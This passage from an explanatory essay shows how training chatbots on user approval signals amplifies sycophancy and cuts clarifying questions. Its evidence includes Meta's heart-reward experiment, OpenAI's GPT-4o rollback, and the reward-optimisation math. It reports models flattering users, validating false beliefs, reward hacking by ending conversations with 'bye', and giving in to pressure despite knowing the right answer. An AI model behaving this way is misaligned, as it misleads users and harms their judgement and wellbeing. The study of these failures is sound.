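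User behaviour was still part of the process, because the annotators chose the more engaging reply and A/B tests measured how much people used each new version. Seven of the eight versions that Meta tested after the public launch increased both how often people used the characters and how much they engaged with them. The largest rises were 8.8% and 19.4% respectively. Over all fifteen versions, the share of replies with positive sentiment rose from about 45% to 60%, and the share with a preachy tone fell from about 25% to under 18%. Nie and colleagues regard both changes as improvements, and they may well be for users who came to chat with a fictional character.

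### High ratings for conversations that may mislead

Users can give a reply a thumbs-up because they enjoy something about it that serves them badly. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for this in conversations with Claude by searching for "disempowerment potential", their term for the risk that a conversation leads someone to false beliefs, to moral judgements that are not their own, or to actions that don't fit their values. In the conversations they describe, Claude confirmed users' theories that they were under surveillance, declared partners "toxic", or wrote romantic messages that users sent word for word.

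An AI classifier graded the risk in each conversation from none to severe. Severe risks were rare. The most common, distorting the user's view of reality, appeared in 0.076% of 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025. Sharma and colleagues analysed ratings in a separate sample of more than 500,000 interactions that users had rated between late 2024 and late 2025.

For all three kinds of risk, conversations with moderate or severe potential received a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than the average rated conversation. This held across subject areas, so the reason isn't merely that people rate conversations about relationships more generously than those about code.

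Ratings diverged by type of harm when the transcript contained signs that harm had already happened. Users who appeared to have adopted a false belief still gave more thumbs-up than average. Users who had acted on the chatbot's advice against their own values, or taken over a moral judgement that wasn't theirs, gave far fewer. This contrast comes partly from the method, because the signs of a false belief included grateful remarks such as "you've opened my eyes", while the signs of the other harms often included regret, such as "it wasn't me" after sending a message the chatbot had written. Users can also report a harm with a thumbs-down only if they notice it and return to the chat, and a user who still believes the surveillance theory hasn't noticed the harm.

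The ratings applied to whole conversations, and Sharma and colleagues could not see how the same users would have rated a more cautious reply. Someone who asks for a message to send to an ex-partner and gets a well-written one has an ordinary reason to be pleased. Users who rate conversations may also differ from those who don't.

Sharma and colleagues then tested whether a reward model would reflect such preferences and push the chatbot towards disempowering replies. They wrote 360 artificial prompts designed to invite such replies and had Claude Sonnet 4.5 answer each one 32 times. A reward model trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies then picked the reply it scored highest from samples of increasing size. Larger samples gave the reward model's scores more influence over the outcome, but the share of disempowering replies did not change substantially.

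This result is mildly reassuring for withheld answers in personal matters. The alternatives to a disempowering reply included declining to give a verdict and turning the question back to the user's own values. The reward model selected neither for nor against these alternatives, although the thumbs data might suggest it would select against them. But a real effect could have gone undetected because the AI grader was inconsistent. It sometimes classified near-identical advice differently because one version added a phrase like "but you know best".

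This study largely leaves out homework. Sharma and colleagues treat help with low-stakes or technical tasks as harmless, and they count a lost skill as disempowering only if the person needs it to see the world accurately or to act on their values. A student who copies out x = 17 and then fails a test would probably not be counted in their figures.

### Meta's training for hearts

The ratings of Claude conversations show what people approve of, but not how training on that approval changes a chatbot. Han and colleagues tested this by training a chatbot on heart reactions, which Meta calls Love reactions. They chose hearts because they were clearly positive, linked to retention and, though rare, numerous enough in total.

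They assembled a million replies from real conversations and raised the share with hearts to 10%, so that the reward model would have enough examples to learn from. The reward model took up to ten turns as context and estimated the probability that a reply would get a heart. Across ten versions of the chatbot, the reward model's average score on a fixed set of prompts correlated at 0.95 with the changes in heart reactions that Meta had measured in A/B tests.

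But it was poor at distinguishing factual from non-factual replies, and Han and colleagues considered it useful only for tone and style. It also gave low scores to some appropriate refusals, because people seldom send a heart after being refused. Filtering such examples out of the training data barely helped, so the team used a separate safety reward to counteract the bias. Hints might attract few hearts for the same reason, but the team did not test them.

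The team then trained three versions of a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model. All three were trained with a weight of 0.7 on a helpfulness reward, learned from expert annotators' comparisons, and 0.3 on the safety reward. They differed only in the weight on the heart reward. Each version answered at least a million prompts from randomly assigned users.

| | Baseline | Moderate | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|
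| Weight on heart reward | 0 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Change in rate of hearts | – | +9.7% | +28% |
| Helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Safety violations on test prompts | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| Refusals of harmless test prompts | 14.9% | 13.8% | 14.6% |
| Replies containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

The gains are small in absolute terms because hearts were rare. A 28% rise means going from about 1,000 hearts per million replies to about 1,280. The estimate for the moderate version is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from under 1% to almost 19%.

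Han and colleagues report that helpfulness fell by 4% in the moderate version and 16% in the aggressive one. These percentages are hard to interpret because the scores have no natural zero. The gap between the baseline and aggressive averages, 0.25, is easier to interpret using the standard formula for reward models trained on comparisons. If two replies differed by that much, annotators would choose the higher-scoring one about 56% of the time. This decline is modest, and a user might not notice it in a single conversation.

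The change in tone was easier to see, as replies became more cheerful and used more exclamation marks. Their average length stayed within 2% of the baseline. Hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship. In one example, a user said their day was going badly. The baseline reply offered sympathy and ended with "What's on your mind?" The reply that the reward model scored higher left out this question, reassured the user that "tough times are temporary", and introduced a list of resources.

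The aggressive version also began ending conversations that users had not finished. In the training data, messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average message to get a heart, because people often send a heart when a pleasant conversation ends. When one user typed gibberish several times, the chatbot replied with a string of farewells, including "Bye! Take care, and I'll be here if you need anything". Han and colleagues give "Bye! Sending Love!" as a typical example and call the pattern reward hacking, meaning that the model gets a high reward without doing what the developers wanted.

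Both versions trained on hearts asked roughly half as many follow-up questions as the baseline. Han and colleagues counted any question at the end of a reply, so their count includes generic offers like "How can I help you further?" as well as useful questions like "Which step did you get stuck on?" The drop is therefore not strong evidence that approval-based training removes useful questions, since the number of those could have fallen by more than half or hardly at all.

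Two signals of user approval conflicted in this experiment. The farewells earned hearts but cut conversations short, so a reward for conversation length would probably have penalised them. Han and colleagues suggest counting the heart reward only when a reply already has a high helpfulness score, which should allow a "bye" when the user expects one but not in answer to gibberish.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

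OpenAI's best-known failure with user feedback involved several changes at once, whereas Meta had changed one weight and kept everything else the same. On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, which about 500 million people used each week. Among other things, the update changed how training used feedback, how the chatbot used its memory of the user, and how recent its data was.

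One of the changes added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down. In its account a week later, OpenAI said that each change had looked beneficial individually, but its "early assessment" was that together they may have tipped the model towards sycophancy. The company believed they had weakened its primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check, and that user feedback, which sometimes favours agreeable replies, had probably amplified the shift. Memory seemed to make the problem worse in some cases, though OpenAI had no evidence that it did so broadly. The account does not include a separate test of the thumbs reward, so readers cannot tell from it how much of the sycophancy came from that reward.

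The results soon spread across social media. Fortune described a screenshot in which a user said they felt like both "god" and a "prophet" and GPT-4o replied, "That's incredibly powerful." The writer Tim Urban pasted chapters of a manuscript into the model and said the feedback made him feel like Mark Twain. OpenAI said the model had also validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions.

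The update generally did well in automated tests of behaviour, but none of the tests that OpenAI ran before releases measured sycophancy. In the A/B test, the small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it. Some expert testers, who spend time talking to each new model before release, said that it felt slightly off, and some were concerned about its tone and style. OpenAI released the update on the basis of the favourable results, despite the testers' impressions, and later called this decision "the wrong call".

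The New York Times interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. According to its report, republished by Khaleej Times as *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, the candidate that stood out in A/B tests was known internally as HH. Four employees said users preferred HH's replies and were more likely to come back to it daily. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone thought HH felt off. Slashdot's *How OpenAI Reacted When Some ChatGPT Users Lost Touch with Reality*, which quotes the same investigation, says OpenAI overruled the team because the tests showed users kept coming back.

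The A/B test was a weak check for flattery. It compared thumbs ratings, side-by-side choices and patterns of use, and a model that flatters people can do well on all of these. The new reward had also trained the model to get thumbs-ups. Such a test can catch a version that engages people less, as Meta's did with its AI characters. A reward model scored version 12 above its predecessor on 70.7% of prompts from user traffic, an unusually high figure, but engagement per active user fell by 2.9% in the A/B test. OpenAI's test gave no such warning because the new version pleased the people who tried it.

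After release, written complaints from a very large audience helped to expose the problem, which the ratings of a small test group had missed. OpenAI spent two days watching early usage and internal signals, including user feedback, and by Sunday 27 April it was clear that the model was not behaving as intended. Late that night the company changed the system prompt to reduce the flattery. On Monday it began a full rollback to the previous version, which took about a day.

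OpenAI then promised to change how it approves releases. It said that problems with a model's behaviour, including hallucination, deception, reliability and personality, could block a launch even when A/B results looked good and the evidence against the model was only qualitative. It also said it would test for sycophancy before release, give more weight to hands-on testing, consider a trial phase for volunteers, and publish known limitations even with small updates. These promises are aimed at flattery and similar faults. A model that had stopped asking clarifying questions could still pass a sycophancy test, because it could answer fully and accurately without flattering the user.

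### User signals at OpenAI after the rollback

In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first statement on the episode, OpenAI said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and would revise its methods to weight long-term satisfaction heavily. By August it said it had changed how it used feedback. In *What we’re optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025), OpenAI says it cares less about time spent or clicks than about whether people do what they came to do, and that less time in the product is often a sign that it worked. It says it also looks at whether people return daily, weekly or monthly, because returning shows that ChatGPT is useful.

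Return visits avoid one weakness of thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, since people have had some time to see how the advice turned out. But according to the New York Times, HH also did well on daily return. Someone may come back because the last answer worked, because they enjoy the praise, or because they still can't solve the next equation alone. A student who has learned the method may have less reason to return.

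Research by OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology also linked extended daily use of ChatGPT to worse outcomes for users' well-being. The researchers stress that this is a correlation, and people who are already struggling may use the chatbot more. Either way, if active days were used to measure satisfaction, these users would be counted as satisfied.

In the August post, OpenAI also announced a behaviour that looks much like withholding an answer. If someone asks "Should I break up with my boyfriend?", ChatGPT should ask questions and help the person weigh the pros and cons instead of giving an answer. OpenAI said it was working with experts on such situations. It presented the change as a decision about how the product ought to behave and did not claim that users had been asking for more questions. Any training on user ratings could still remove friction added in this way.

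Commercial pressure made user signals more attractive again within months. The Decoder, summarising the New York Times investigation, reports that ChatGPT's product head declared a "Code Orange" in October 2025 over competition. The new GPT-5 was not connecting with users emotionally, and OpenAI aimed to raise daily users by 5% by the end of the year. Futurism's *Sweating AI Bullets* cites a Wall Street Journal report that chief executive Sam Altman wanted to make "better use of user signals". Futurism took this to mean more engagement, even if that meant more sycophancy. The phrase by itself could equally describe the long-term measures OpenAI had promised in the spring.

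OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026. By the company's count, 0.1% of users still chose it every day, which Fortune (2026) estimated at about 100,000 people. Some of them complained that the newer GPT-5.2 lacked its warmth, partly because of guardrails meant to discourage the kind of relationship they had formed with the older model. OpenAI removed GPT-4o even though their daily use would have counted in its favour on any measure of return visits. In its posts on the rollback and its aftermath, OpenAI does not disclose how much weight thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings or return visits carry in training, so outsiders cannot tell how far the practice behind the update has changed.

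### Agreeable tone is easier to detect than missing hints

There is good evidence that training on user reactions makes a chatbot more agreeable. Meta's heart experiment is the strongest, because the three versions differed only in one reward and real users received them at random. The GPT-4o update did more visible damage, but that damage had several possible causes. Warmth is also easy to train. A chatbot can add a cheerful phrase to almost any reply, so even a rare signal such as a heart offers many chances to reward warmth.

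It is harder to judge whether a drop in questions makes a chatbot worse. Nie and colleagues found that thumbs ratings favoured long answers over clarifying questions, and Han and colleagues found that follow-up questions fell by half. For many people, a chatbot improves when it stops asking "Anything else?", and neither team reported how many of the lost questions would have changed the answer or whether users ended up with worse help.

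None of these experiments tested hints. The hearts came mostly from conversations about companionship, recommendations and personal writing, and Meta's characters are meant for entertainment and company. Students who ask for help with an exercise may react differently, and some might give a heart to a tutor that helped them reach the answer.

Even then, the heart could go to the wrong message. The chatbot might give the student two hints, and the student might work out x = 17 and put a heart on the chatbot's next reply, "Exactly right, well done!" Both Meta teams trained their models one reply at a time, so their methods would reward the congratulations but not the hints. A developer could instead spread the credit over the whole conversation, which would reward the hints too.

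An experiment could settle much of this. A developer would randomly assign students a tutor that gives hints or one that gives answers, record their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, conversation length and return visits, and then test them without the chatbot. The Turkish school trial used random assignment and an exam, but its published results do not cover thumbs ratings or return visits. Meta and OpenAI routinely collect these reactions but would need to add an exam.

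## How a small preference in ratings becomes a large change in behaviour

If raters prefer a direct answer to a hint in seven comparisons out of ten, a model trained on their choices may give hints much less often than three times in ten. The size of the change depends on how the reward model turns choices into scores and on how hard the developer then trains for those scores. Together, the standard mathematical descriptions of these two steps show when training makes a behaviour more or less common.

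### From comparisons to rewards

Most reward models rest on a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It gives every reply a reward r, and the chance that one reply beats another depends only on the difference between their rewards:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

Here exp(t) is the number e, about 2.718, raised to the power t. Two replies with equal rewards each win half the time. The formula is easier to use in terms of log-odds, the natural logarithm of the chance of winning divided by the chance of losing:

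ln(P / (1 − P)) = r(A) − r(B)

A win rate of 70% means odds of 7 to 3, so the rewards differ by ln(7/3), or about 0.85. A win rate of 90% means they differ by ln 9, or about 2.2. Training adjusts the reward model so that its predicted win rates match the raters' choices as closely as possible. The earlier conversion of Meta's helpfulness scores into a win rate used the same formula.

### Reward against distance from the reference policy

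For a given prompt, let π₀(y) be the probability that the reference policy gives reply y, and π(y) the probability under the new policy. Training looks for the new policy that maximises

average reward − (1/β) × KL(π, π₀)

KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the new policy has moved from the old one. It is the average of ln(π(y)/π₀(y)) over the replies the new policy gives. It is zero if the two policies are identical and grows as the new one concentrates on replies the old one rarely gave. A larger optimisation pressure β weakens the penalty on this divergence. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (Raheja and Pochhi, 2026) uses the opposite convention and multiplies the penalty by β, so a larger β there means less pressure.

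The best policy has a simple form. Moving a tiny amount of probability to reply y changes the objective, per unit moved, by r(y) − (1/β)(ln(π(y)/π₀(y)) + 1). At the optimum this quantity must be the same for every reply, since otherwise moving probability from a reply with a low value to one with a high value would improve the result. Solving for π(y) gives

π(y) = π₀(y) × exp(β × r(y)) / Z

Training multiplies each reply's old probability by a weight, exp(β × r(y)), where r(y) is the reply's reward. It then divides by Z, the average weight of the reference policy's replies, so that the probabilities add up to 1.

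DPO aims for the same policy without a separate reward model. Rearranging the solution gives each reply's reward as (1/β) × ln(π(y)/π₀(y)) plus a constant, and the constant cancels when a rater compares two replies to the same prompt. Raheja and Pochhi add that, to reach the optimum, DPO needs comparisons covering a much wider range of replies than methods that generate new replies during training.

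### When a behaviour becomes more common

*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, by Itai Shapira, Gerdus Benadè and Ariel Procaccia, works out what this solution does to a particular behaviour. Let g(y) be 1 if a reply shows the behaviour and 0 if it does not. The average of g over the reference policy's replies is the behaviour's starting share, p. After training, the share is the average of g × exp(βr) over those same replies, divided by Z. Subtracting the starting share leaves

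change in share = Cov(g, exp(βr)) / Z

The covariance, Cov, is the average of the product of two quantities minus the product of their averages. Here it is positive when replies that show the behaviour carry more weight, on average, than replies that do not. Z is always positive, so a behaviour becomes more common exactly when it is correlated with higher weighted reward among the replies the model was already giving.

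For small β, exp(βr) is close to 1 + βr and Z is close to 1. The result then simplifies to

change in share ≈ β × p × (1 − p) × reward gap

The reward gap is the average reward of replies that show the behaviour minus the average reward of those that don't. Under weak pressure, its sign alone determines whether the behaviour becomes more or less common. The factor p × (1 − p) is largest when the model shows the behaviour half the time, and zero when it always or never does. A model that never gives hints will not learn to give them through this process, however much raters like them, because there are no hints to reinforce.

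### A worked example with withheld answers

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia wrote about agreement with false beliefs, but their algebra holds for any behaviour that is either present or absent in a reply. Applying it to withheld answers is an extension of their work, and the figures below are invented to show the mechanism.

Suppose that 20% of a model's replies to students withhold the answer and 80% give it directly, and that raters prefer the direct answer in 70% of comparisons between the two kinds. Suppose also that all replies of the same kind have the same reward. Only differences in reward matter, so we can set the reward for withholding replies to 0. The reward for direct answers is then ln(7/3), or about 0.85.

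At β = 1, a withholding reply has a weight of exp(0) = 1, and a direct answer has a weight of exp(0.85) = 7/3, about 2.33. Multiplying the old shares by these weights gives 0.2 × 1 = 0.2 for withholding and 0.8 × 2.33 = 1.87 for direct answers. They add up to 2.07, so the new share of withholding replies is 0.2 / 2.07, or 9.7%.

At β = 3, the weight of a direct answer is (7/3)³, or about 12.7. Direct answers contribute 0.8 × 12.7 = 10.16 to a total of 10.36. The trained model therefore withholds in 0.2 / 10.36, or 1.9%, of its replies, although 30% of the raters' choices favoured withholding.

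| Direct answers win | Reward gap of withholding | Share withheld at β = 1 | Share withheld at β = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | +0.41 | 27.3% | 45.8% |
| 50% | 0 | 20% | 20% |
| 55% | −0.20 | 17.0% | 12.0% |
| 70% | −0.85 | 9.7% | 1.9% |

At β = 1, training multiplies the starting odds of a direct answer by the raters' odds once, and at β = 3 it does so three times. A higher β can therefore turn a mild preference among raters into near-uniform behaviour in the model. At β = 1, the share of withheld answers would fall to 1.9% only if raters favoured direct answers in 93% of comparisons. If raters instead chose hints 60% of the time, training at β = 3 would more than double the share of withheld answers.

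Without any penalty for distance, the policy would always give the reply with the highest reward. Raheja and Pochhi discuss this as "preference collapse", in which minority preferences disappear from the model's behaviour. All these figures are for a single training round, and further rounds could compound the change.

### Picking the best of several replies

Developers can also use a reward model without changing the policy. In best-of-N selection, the model writes N replies to a prompt and the user sees the one with the highest reward. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia show that this selection has the same kind of effect as training. Suppose U is the share of the model's replies that score no higher than a given reply. The user sees that reply only if none of the other N − 1 scores higher, so selection multiplies its probability by N × U^(N−1). A behaviour becomes more common if replies that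 show it tend to rank high, and increasing N has a similar effect to increasing β.

In the example, a withholding reply is selected only if every candidate withholds. With two candidates the chance is 0.2 × 0.2 = 4%, and with four it is 0.16%. Selection uses only the order of the rewards, so the results would be the same even if direct answers won just 51% of comparisons. In practice, some hints score higher than some direct answers, so withholding would decline less abruptly.

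Best-of-N can also leave a behaviour about as common as before, as it did in the earlier test of disempowering replies from Claude. The formula gives that result when the behaviour is only weakly correlated with a reply's rank.

### When the majority preference gives the wrong prediction

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia prove that when the Bradley–Terry formula fits the raters' choices, the reward gap between the two kinds of reply equals the average log-odds that raters prefer one kind to the other, taken over all pairs that contain one reply of each kind. A few strong preferences for one kind can therefore outweigh many weak preferences for the other, so counting which kind wins more often is not always enough to find the sign of the gap.

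Suppose nine in ten direct answers to the algebra problem are correct and beat a hint 60% of the time. The rest contain an obvious blunder and lose 99% of the time. Direct answers still win 54% of all comparisons with hints. But their average log-odds of winning are 0.9 × 0.41 − 0.1 × 4.60, or about −0.09, so their average reward is lower than that of hints. Very weak training would therefore make hints slightly more common.

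Stronger training reverses this. At β = 1, blunders have almost no weight left, and correct direct answers have a weight of 1.5 against 1 for hints, so the share of withheld answers falls from 20% to 15.6%.

Rare replies with very high rewards can have the opposite effect. Suppose every direct answer has a reward of 1, while 95% of hints have a reward of 0 and the other 5% have a reward of 5. Hints have a lower average reward, 0.25, and weak training makes them less common. At β = 1, however, the outstanding hints each have a weight of exp(5), about 148, and withheld answers rise from 20% to 43%. A developer who measured only the average gap would wrongly predict a fall. This is mildly encouraging for hints, because if a model sometimes gives one that raters love, strong optimisation can make such hints more common.

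### Agreement in human preference data

Researchers have measured preferences for agreement far more often than preferences for withheld answers. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) analysed 15,000 pairs of replies from a public dataset that Anthropic had collected to train helpful assistants. GPT-4 labelled how the replies in each pair differed on 23 features, such as which was more truthful or more assertive, and a statistical model used the labels to predict which reply people preferred. Each feature shifted a reply's chance of being chosen by at most about six percentage points. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the most predictive features. Raters also favoured truthful replies, other things being equal.

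The reward model used to train Claude 2, a 2023 chatbot, had a similar mixture. Sharma and colleagues used it to score replies to users who stated one of 266 misconceptions. It scored a persuasive reply that endorsed the misconception above a bare correction 95% of the time. Corrections that explained why the user was wrong usually scored higher than the endorsement, but on the hardest misconceptions the endorsement scored higher 45% of the time. Crowd workers also generally chose the explained correction, but less reliably as the misconceptions got harder. The workers were judging replies to someone else's claim and could not look anything up, and the endorsements were the most convincing of thousands of attempts.

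Optimisation had mixed effects on sycophancy. Best-of-N selection with this reward model reduced two forms of it, including repeating a user's mistaken attribution of a poem. That form increased during the reinforcement learning that produced Claude 2, as did giving warmer feedback on writing the user said they liked. Sycophancy was present before reinforcement learning began, so pretraining and supervised fine-tuning probably contributed.

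A larger audit from Meta, *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026), suggests that the preference for agreement is real but varies. It used an AI grader to rate how far each reply agreed with the user and whether the user's claim deserved agreement. It then took the share of comparisons in which the preferred reply was more agreeable and subtracted the share in which it was less agreeable.

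| Dataset | Who chose | Preferred reply more agreeable | Less agreeable | Difference | Difference on false moral or interpersonal claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | Crowd workers imagining the request was theirs | 35.5% | 24.9% | +10.6 | +3.4 |
| Chatbot Arena | Users of an open website | 28.4% | 19.8% | +8.6 | +23.4 |
| Community Alignment | Annotators in five countries | 15.8% | 14.3% | +1.5 | −2.3 |

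In the remaining comparisons, the two replies agreed with the user equally. Much of the preference for agreement was harmless because the user was right. But on false claims about morals or other people, Chatbot Arena's voters strongly favoured agreement, while Community Alignment's annotators slightly favoured correction.

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia conjecture that there will be more sycophancy when the person who wrote the prompt also judges the replies, since that person may share the misconception in it. This would fit the contrast here, because Chatbot Arena's voters judge replies to their own messages. However, the datasets also differ in their models, topics and instructions, so the comparison does not test the conjecture.

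The effect of these preferences depends on how strongly training optimises for them. Excluding ties, raters preferred the more agreeable reply 59% of the time in HH-RLHF and 52% in Community Alignment. If 20% of a model's replies corrected the user before training, and raters preferred agreeing replies over correcting ones at those rates, training at β = 3 would reduce that share to about 8% and 16% respectively. These figures are rough because the audit compared how agreeable the replies were, and often both replies corrected the user or neither did. Bhattacharjee and colleagues did not train a model on the human choices.

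But they did train a small model, Llama 3.2 3B, with an AI judge instead of human raters. They searched for 20 appealing values, such as supportiveness and social harmony, that seemed likely to make a judge favour sycophancy, and had Claude write grading criteria for each value and its opposite. The criteria for social harmony rewarded avoiding "contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong". After ten training steps, models trained towards the values agreed inappropriately 0.34 percentage points more often than models trained towards their opposites. The difference grew to 1.07 points at step 250, 1.66 at step 500 and 2.95 at step 1,000.

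Amplification thus continued as training went on, but the effect was small even with values selected to produce it. Some values picked at random raised inappropriate agreement and others lowered it. Among the 20 selected values, only emphasising mentorship did not raise it above the level under a neutral judge. One run on a small model is weak evidence, but it fits the idea that criteria based on teaching need not favour agreement.

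### Testing the prediction on disagreement

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia tested whether the reward gap predicts the direction of change. In some prompts, the user asked a factual question and suggested a wrong answer, such as that unused muscle becomes fat. In others, the user challenged a correct answer with "Are you sure?" For each prompt, they instructed a model to write 64 replies that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected them. Three public reward models, with 0.4 to 7 billion parameters, then scored all 128.

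Agreement had a higher average reward than correction on roughly 30% to 40% of prompts under each of the three reward models. The researchers split the prompts by which had scored higher, then applied best-of-N selection to replies from a different model. As N grew, sycophancy rose on the prompts where agreement had scored higher and fell on those where correction had.

Optimising for human preferences made the model more truthful on most prompts, because the reward model scored the truthful response higher on those prompts. A developer who weakened optimisation on all prompts to limit sycophancy would also lose that improvement. The same should hold for hints. If raters prefer a hint when a student says they are practising and an answer when a student is checking their work, optimisation could strengthen both habits.

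The 64 agreeing and 64 correcting replies came from different instructions, so they may also have differed in tone. If the agreeing replies were more encouraging, a reward model that scores encouragement highly would seem to favour agreement. The researchers did not control for length or sentiment, so the 30% to 40% figure may overstate or understate the preference for agreement itself. Their reward models are also small and open, and leading companies may use much better ones.

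They also compared a fine-tuned model with a version of it that had gone through reinforcement learning, and found that the reinforcement-learned version was more sycophantic over the full set of prompts. This fits the theory, but supports it less strongly than the split by reward gap does, because the theory predicts opposite changes on different prompts and an overall average mixes them.

### Subtracting a penalty for agreement

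If agreement earns too much reward, a developer can subtract some. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia propose a penalty, λ, for each reply that agrees with a false belief. Let m₁ be the average weight, exp(βr), of agreeing replies, and m₀ the average weight of correcting ones. Training multiplies the odds of agreement by m₁/m₀, and the penalty multiplies them by exp(−βλ). The two cancel when

λ = (1/β) × ln(m₁/m₀)

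If m₁ is smaller than m₀, training already reduces agreement and the penalty is zero. Of all policies that agree no more often than the starting policy, the penalised policy is the closest in KL divergence to the one ordinary training would have produced, so it disturbs the other effects of training as little as possible. In the hint example, the corresponding correction subtracts 0.85 from the reward for every direct answer, which keeps withheld answers at 20% for any β.

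The penalty stops agreement from growing but does not remove the agreement already there, and Claude 2 was already sycophantic when its reinforcement learning began. Keeping hints at their starting share of 20% would be just as arbitrary, because there is no reason to think that share is right for students.

It also requires judging, for every reply during training, whether the user's belief is false and whether the reply endorses it. A model can endorse a belief by omission, and a detector may not reliably distinguish neutrality from soft approval. Training against an imperfect detector then rewards whatever the detector misses. Detecting withheld answers would be harder, since the detector would have to distinguish a hint meant to make the student try from a vague reply that hides the model's ignorance.

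The proposal is theoretical, and its creators did not train a model with it. They cite earlier work by Papadatos and Freedman in which subtracting an agreement score made best-of-N selection less sycophantic, which suggests that such signals can work. They leave open whether the penalty can reduce sycophancy without losing the other benefits of preference training.

Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, found that models revise their answers in response to claims attributed to outside sources as well as to users, and do so more when a claim seems better supported. The internal components behind deference to the user also matter for this wider, useful tendency to update on new information. A model trained to agree less might therefore become worse at accepting a correction from a user who is right, even though the penalty applies only to false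 beliefs.

### How far real training departs from the theory

The exp(βr) solution assumes perfect optimisation against a reward model trained on unlimited data. Real training stops earlier, and its result depends on the algorithm and the model's capacity. Real reward models are also least reliable on unfamiliar replies, which strong optimisation tends to produce. According to Raheja and Pochhi, measured reward keeps rising as the policy moves away from its starting point, while true quality peaks and then declines. In practice, a β of 3 might produce a model with worse faults than being helpful but giving few hints. Meta's chatbot, for example, said goodbye to people who were still talking.

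The Bradley–Terry formula may also fail to describe the raters. It cannot represent cycles, such as when people prefer a hint to a short answer, a short answer to a worked solution, and a worked solution to a hint. It also gives each reply one reward for everybody, even if half the raters are students and half are teachers. The result can tolerate some misfit, by a bound that Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia prove. If all win rates lie between 10% and 90%, the bound implies that log-odds of 0.85 in favour of direct answers still produce a positive reward gap when the reward model's predicted win rates are wrong by less than about 7.6 percentage points on average.

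Some ratings may not express a stable preference. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) argues that people often make up a judgement on the spot, especially about values or unfamiliar questions. Removing the most inconsistent annotators from the data changed the majority verdict on whether content was harmful for 18.6% of prompts. Choosing between two replies to an algebra question may be easier than judging harm. But a rater who has never thought about whether a chatbot should withhold answers might choose differently if the instructions mentioned that the student had a test next week, and training would amplify either choice equally.

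### Sycophancy in the models of 2026

The theory predicts no single trend in sycophancy, since the outcome depends on each developer's data, rewards and pressure. Measurements of released models fit this prediction. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) compares 102 models from 17 companies, including GPT-5.6 and Claude Fable 5.1. All of them gave more considerations for the user's position than against it, and newer models were neither more nor less sycophantic than older ones. *The Granularity Gap* (2026) found that Google's Gemini models became more sycophantic between versions 2.0 and 2.5, then returned to about the earlier level with version 3.0.

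In *Measuring and Detecting Harmful AI Sycophancy* (2026), models reversed their stance on from 5.3% of topics (Gemini 3 Flash) to 55.7% (Mistral 7B, a much smaller open model). More capable models generally reversed less often.

Capable models still give way under sustained pressure. In *SPINE*, Tang, Wei and colleagues (2026) had an AI play a user who confidently held to a false belief and gave a new argument for it in each message, for up to 25 turns. They counted it as a collapse when the tested model stated that belief as its own view.

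| Model | False factual belief, within 5 turns | Within 25 turns | Stereotype, within 5 turns | Within 25 turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 25% | 65% | 0% | 20% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 42% | 74% | 9% | 21% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 50% | 92% | 30% | 55% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 51% | 97% | 41% | 62% |

The factual figures include the 2% to 8% of cases in which the model did not know the right answer to begin with. Claude Sonnet 5 also served as the judge, which may have affected its own score. Few real users argue about one fact for 25 turns, but the results are already high after five. Tang and colleagues could read some models' reasoning, which still contained the correct position in 50% to 89% of the collapses they analysed. These models often had the right answer available but gave the user's answer instead. We would expect this if training had rewarded agreement, but testing finished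 models cannot identify the cause.

Models are also sycophantic in shorter, more ordinary conversations. *FIGS* (Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues, 2026) simulated users who sent five messages about topics such as work, health or family and pressed for the reply they wanted. Under an ordinary system prompt, Grok 4.6 was sycophantic in 26.2% of conversations, GPT-6 Astra in 27.4% and Gemini 3.8 Flash in 64.4%. Everyday rates are probably lower, because the study favoured scenarios in which another model had failed. In 94% of the sycophantic conversations, the sycophancy appeared after the model's first reply, so a test of single replies would miss it.

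Instructions to put accuracy first cut the sycophancy rate to 3.1% for GPT-6 Astra and 7.4% for Gemini 3.8 Flash. Training had evidently left these models able to disagree, even if they didn't by default. But the instructions also made their replies colder. Gemini 3.8 Flash ignored, distorted or overrode what users had shared about their feelings and choices in 41.8% of the conversations designed to test this, up from 5.5%. A prompt that asked for both accuracy and warmth avoided the coldness and cut GPT-6 Astra's sycophancy to 8.2%, although the researchers had tuned that prompt to their own scoring rules.

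Pulipaka and colleagues advise against using their automated judge as a training reward, although it scores sycophancy and coldness separately and so might seem suited to an agreement penalty. A model trained on it would learn to satisfy the judge's reading of ten rules, and under enough optimisation pressure the model would drift away from the behaviour the rules describe.

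## Why models answer before asking what the user means

Raters can read an agreeable reply or a correction in full, but a clarifying question is harder to judge because most of its value lies in a later reply that they usually never see.

### What a question is worth after one turn and after two

Suppose ten people ask a chatbot when the football season starts. Six mean soccer and four mean American football. The chatbot could give the date for soccer, or it could ask which sport they mean.

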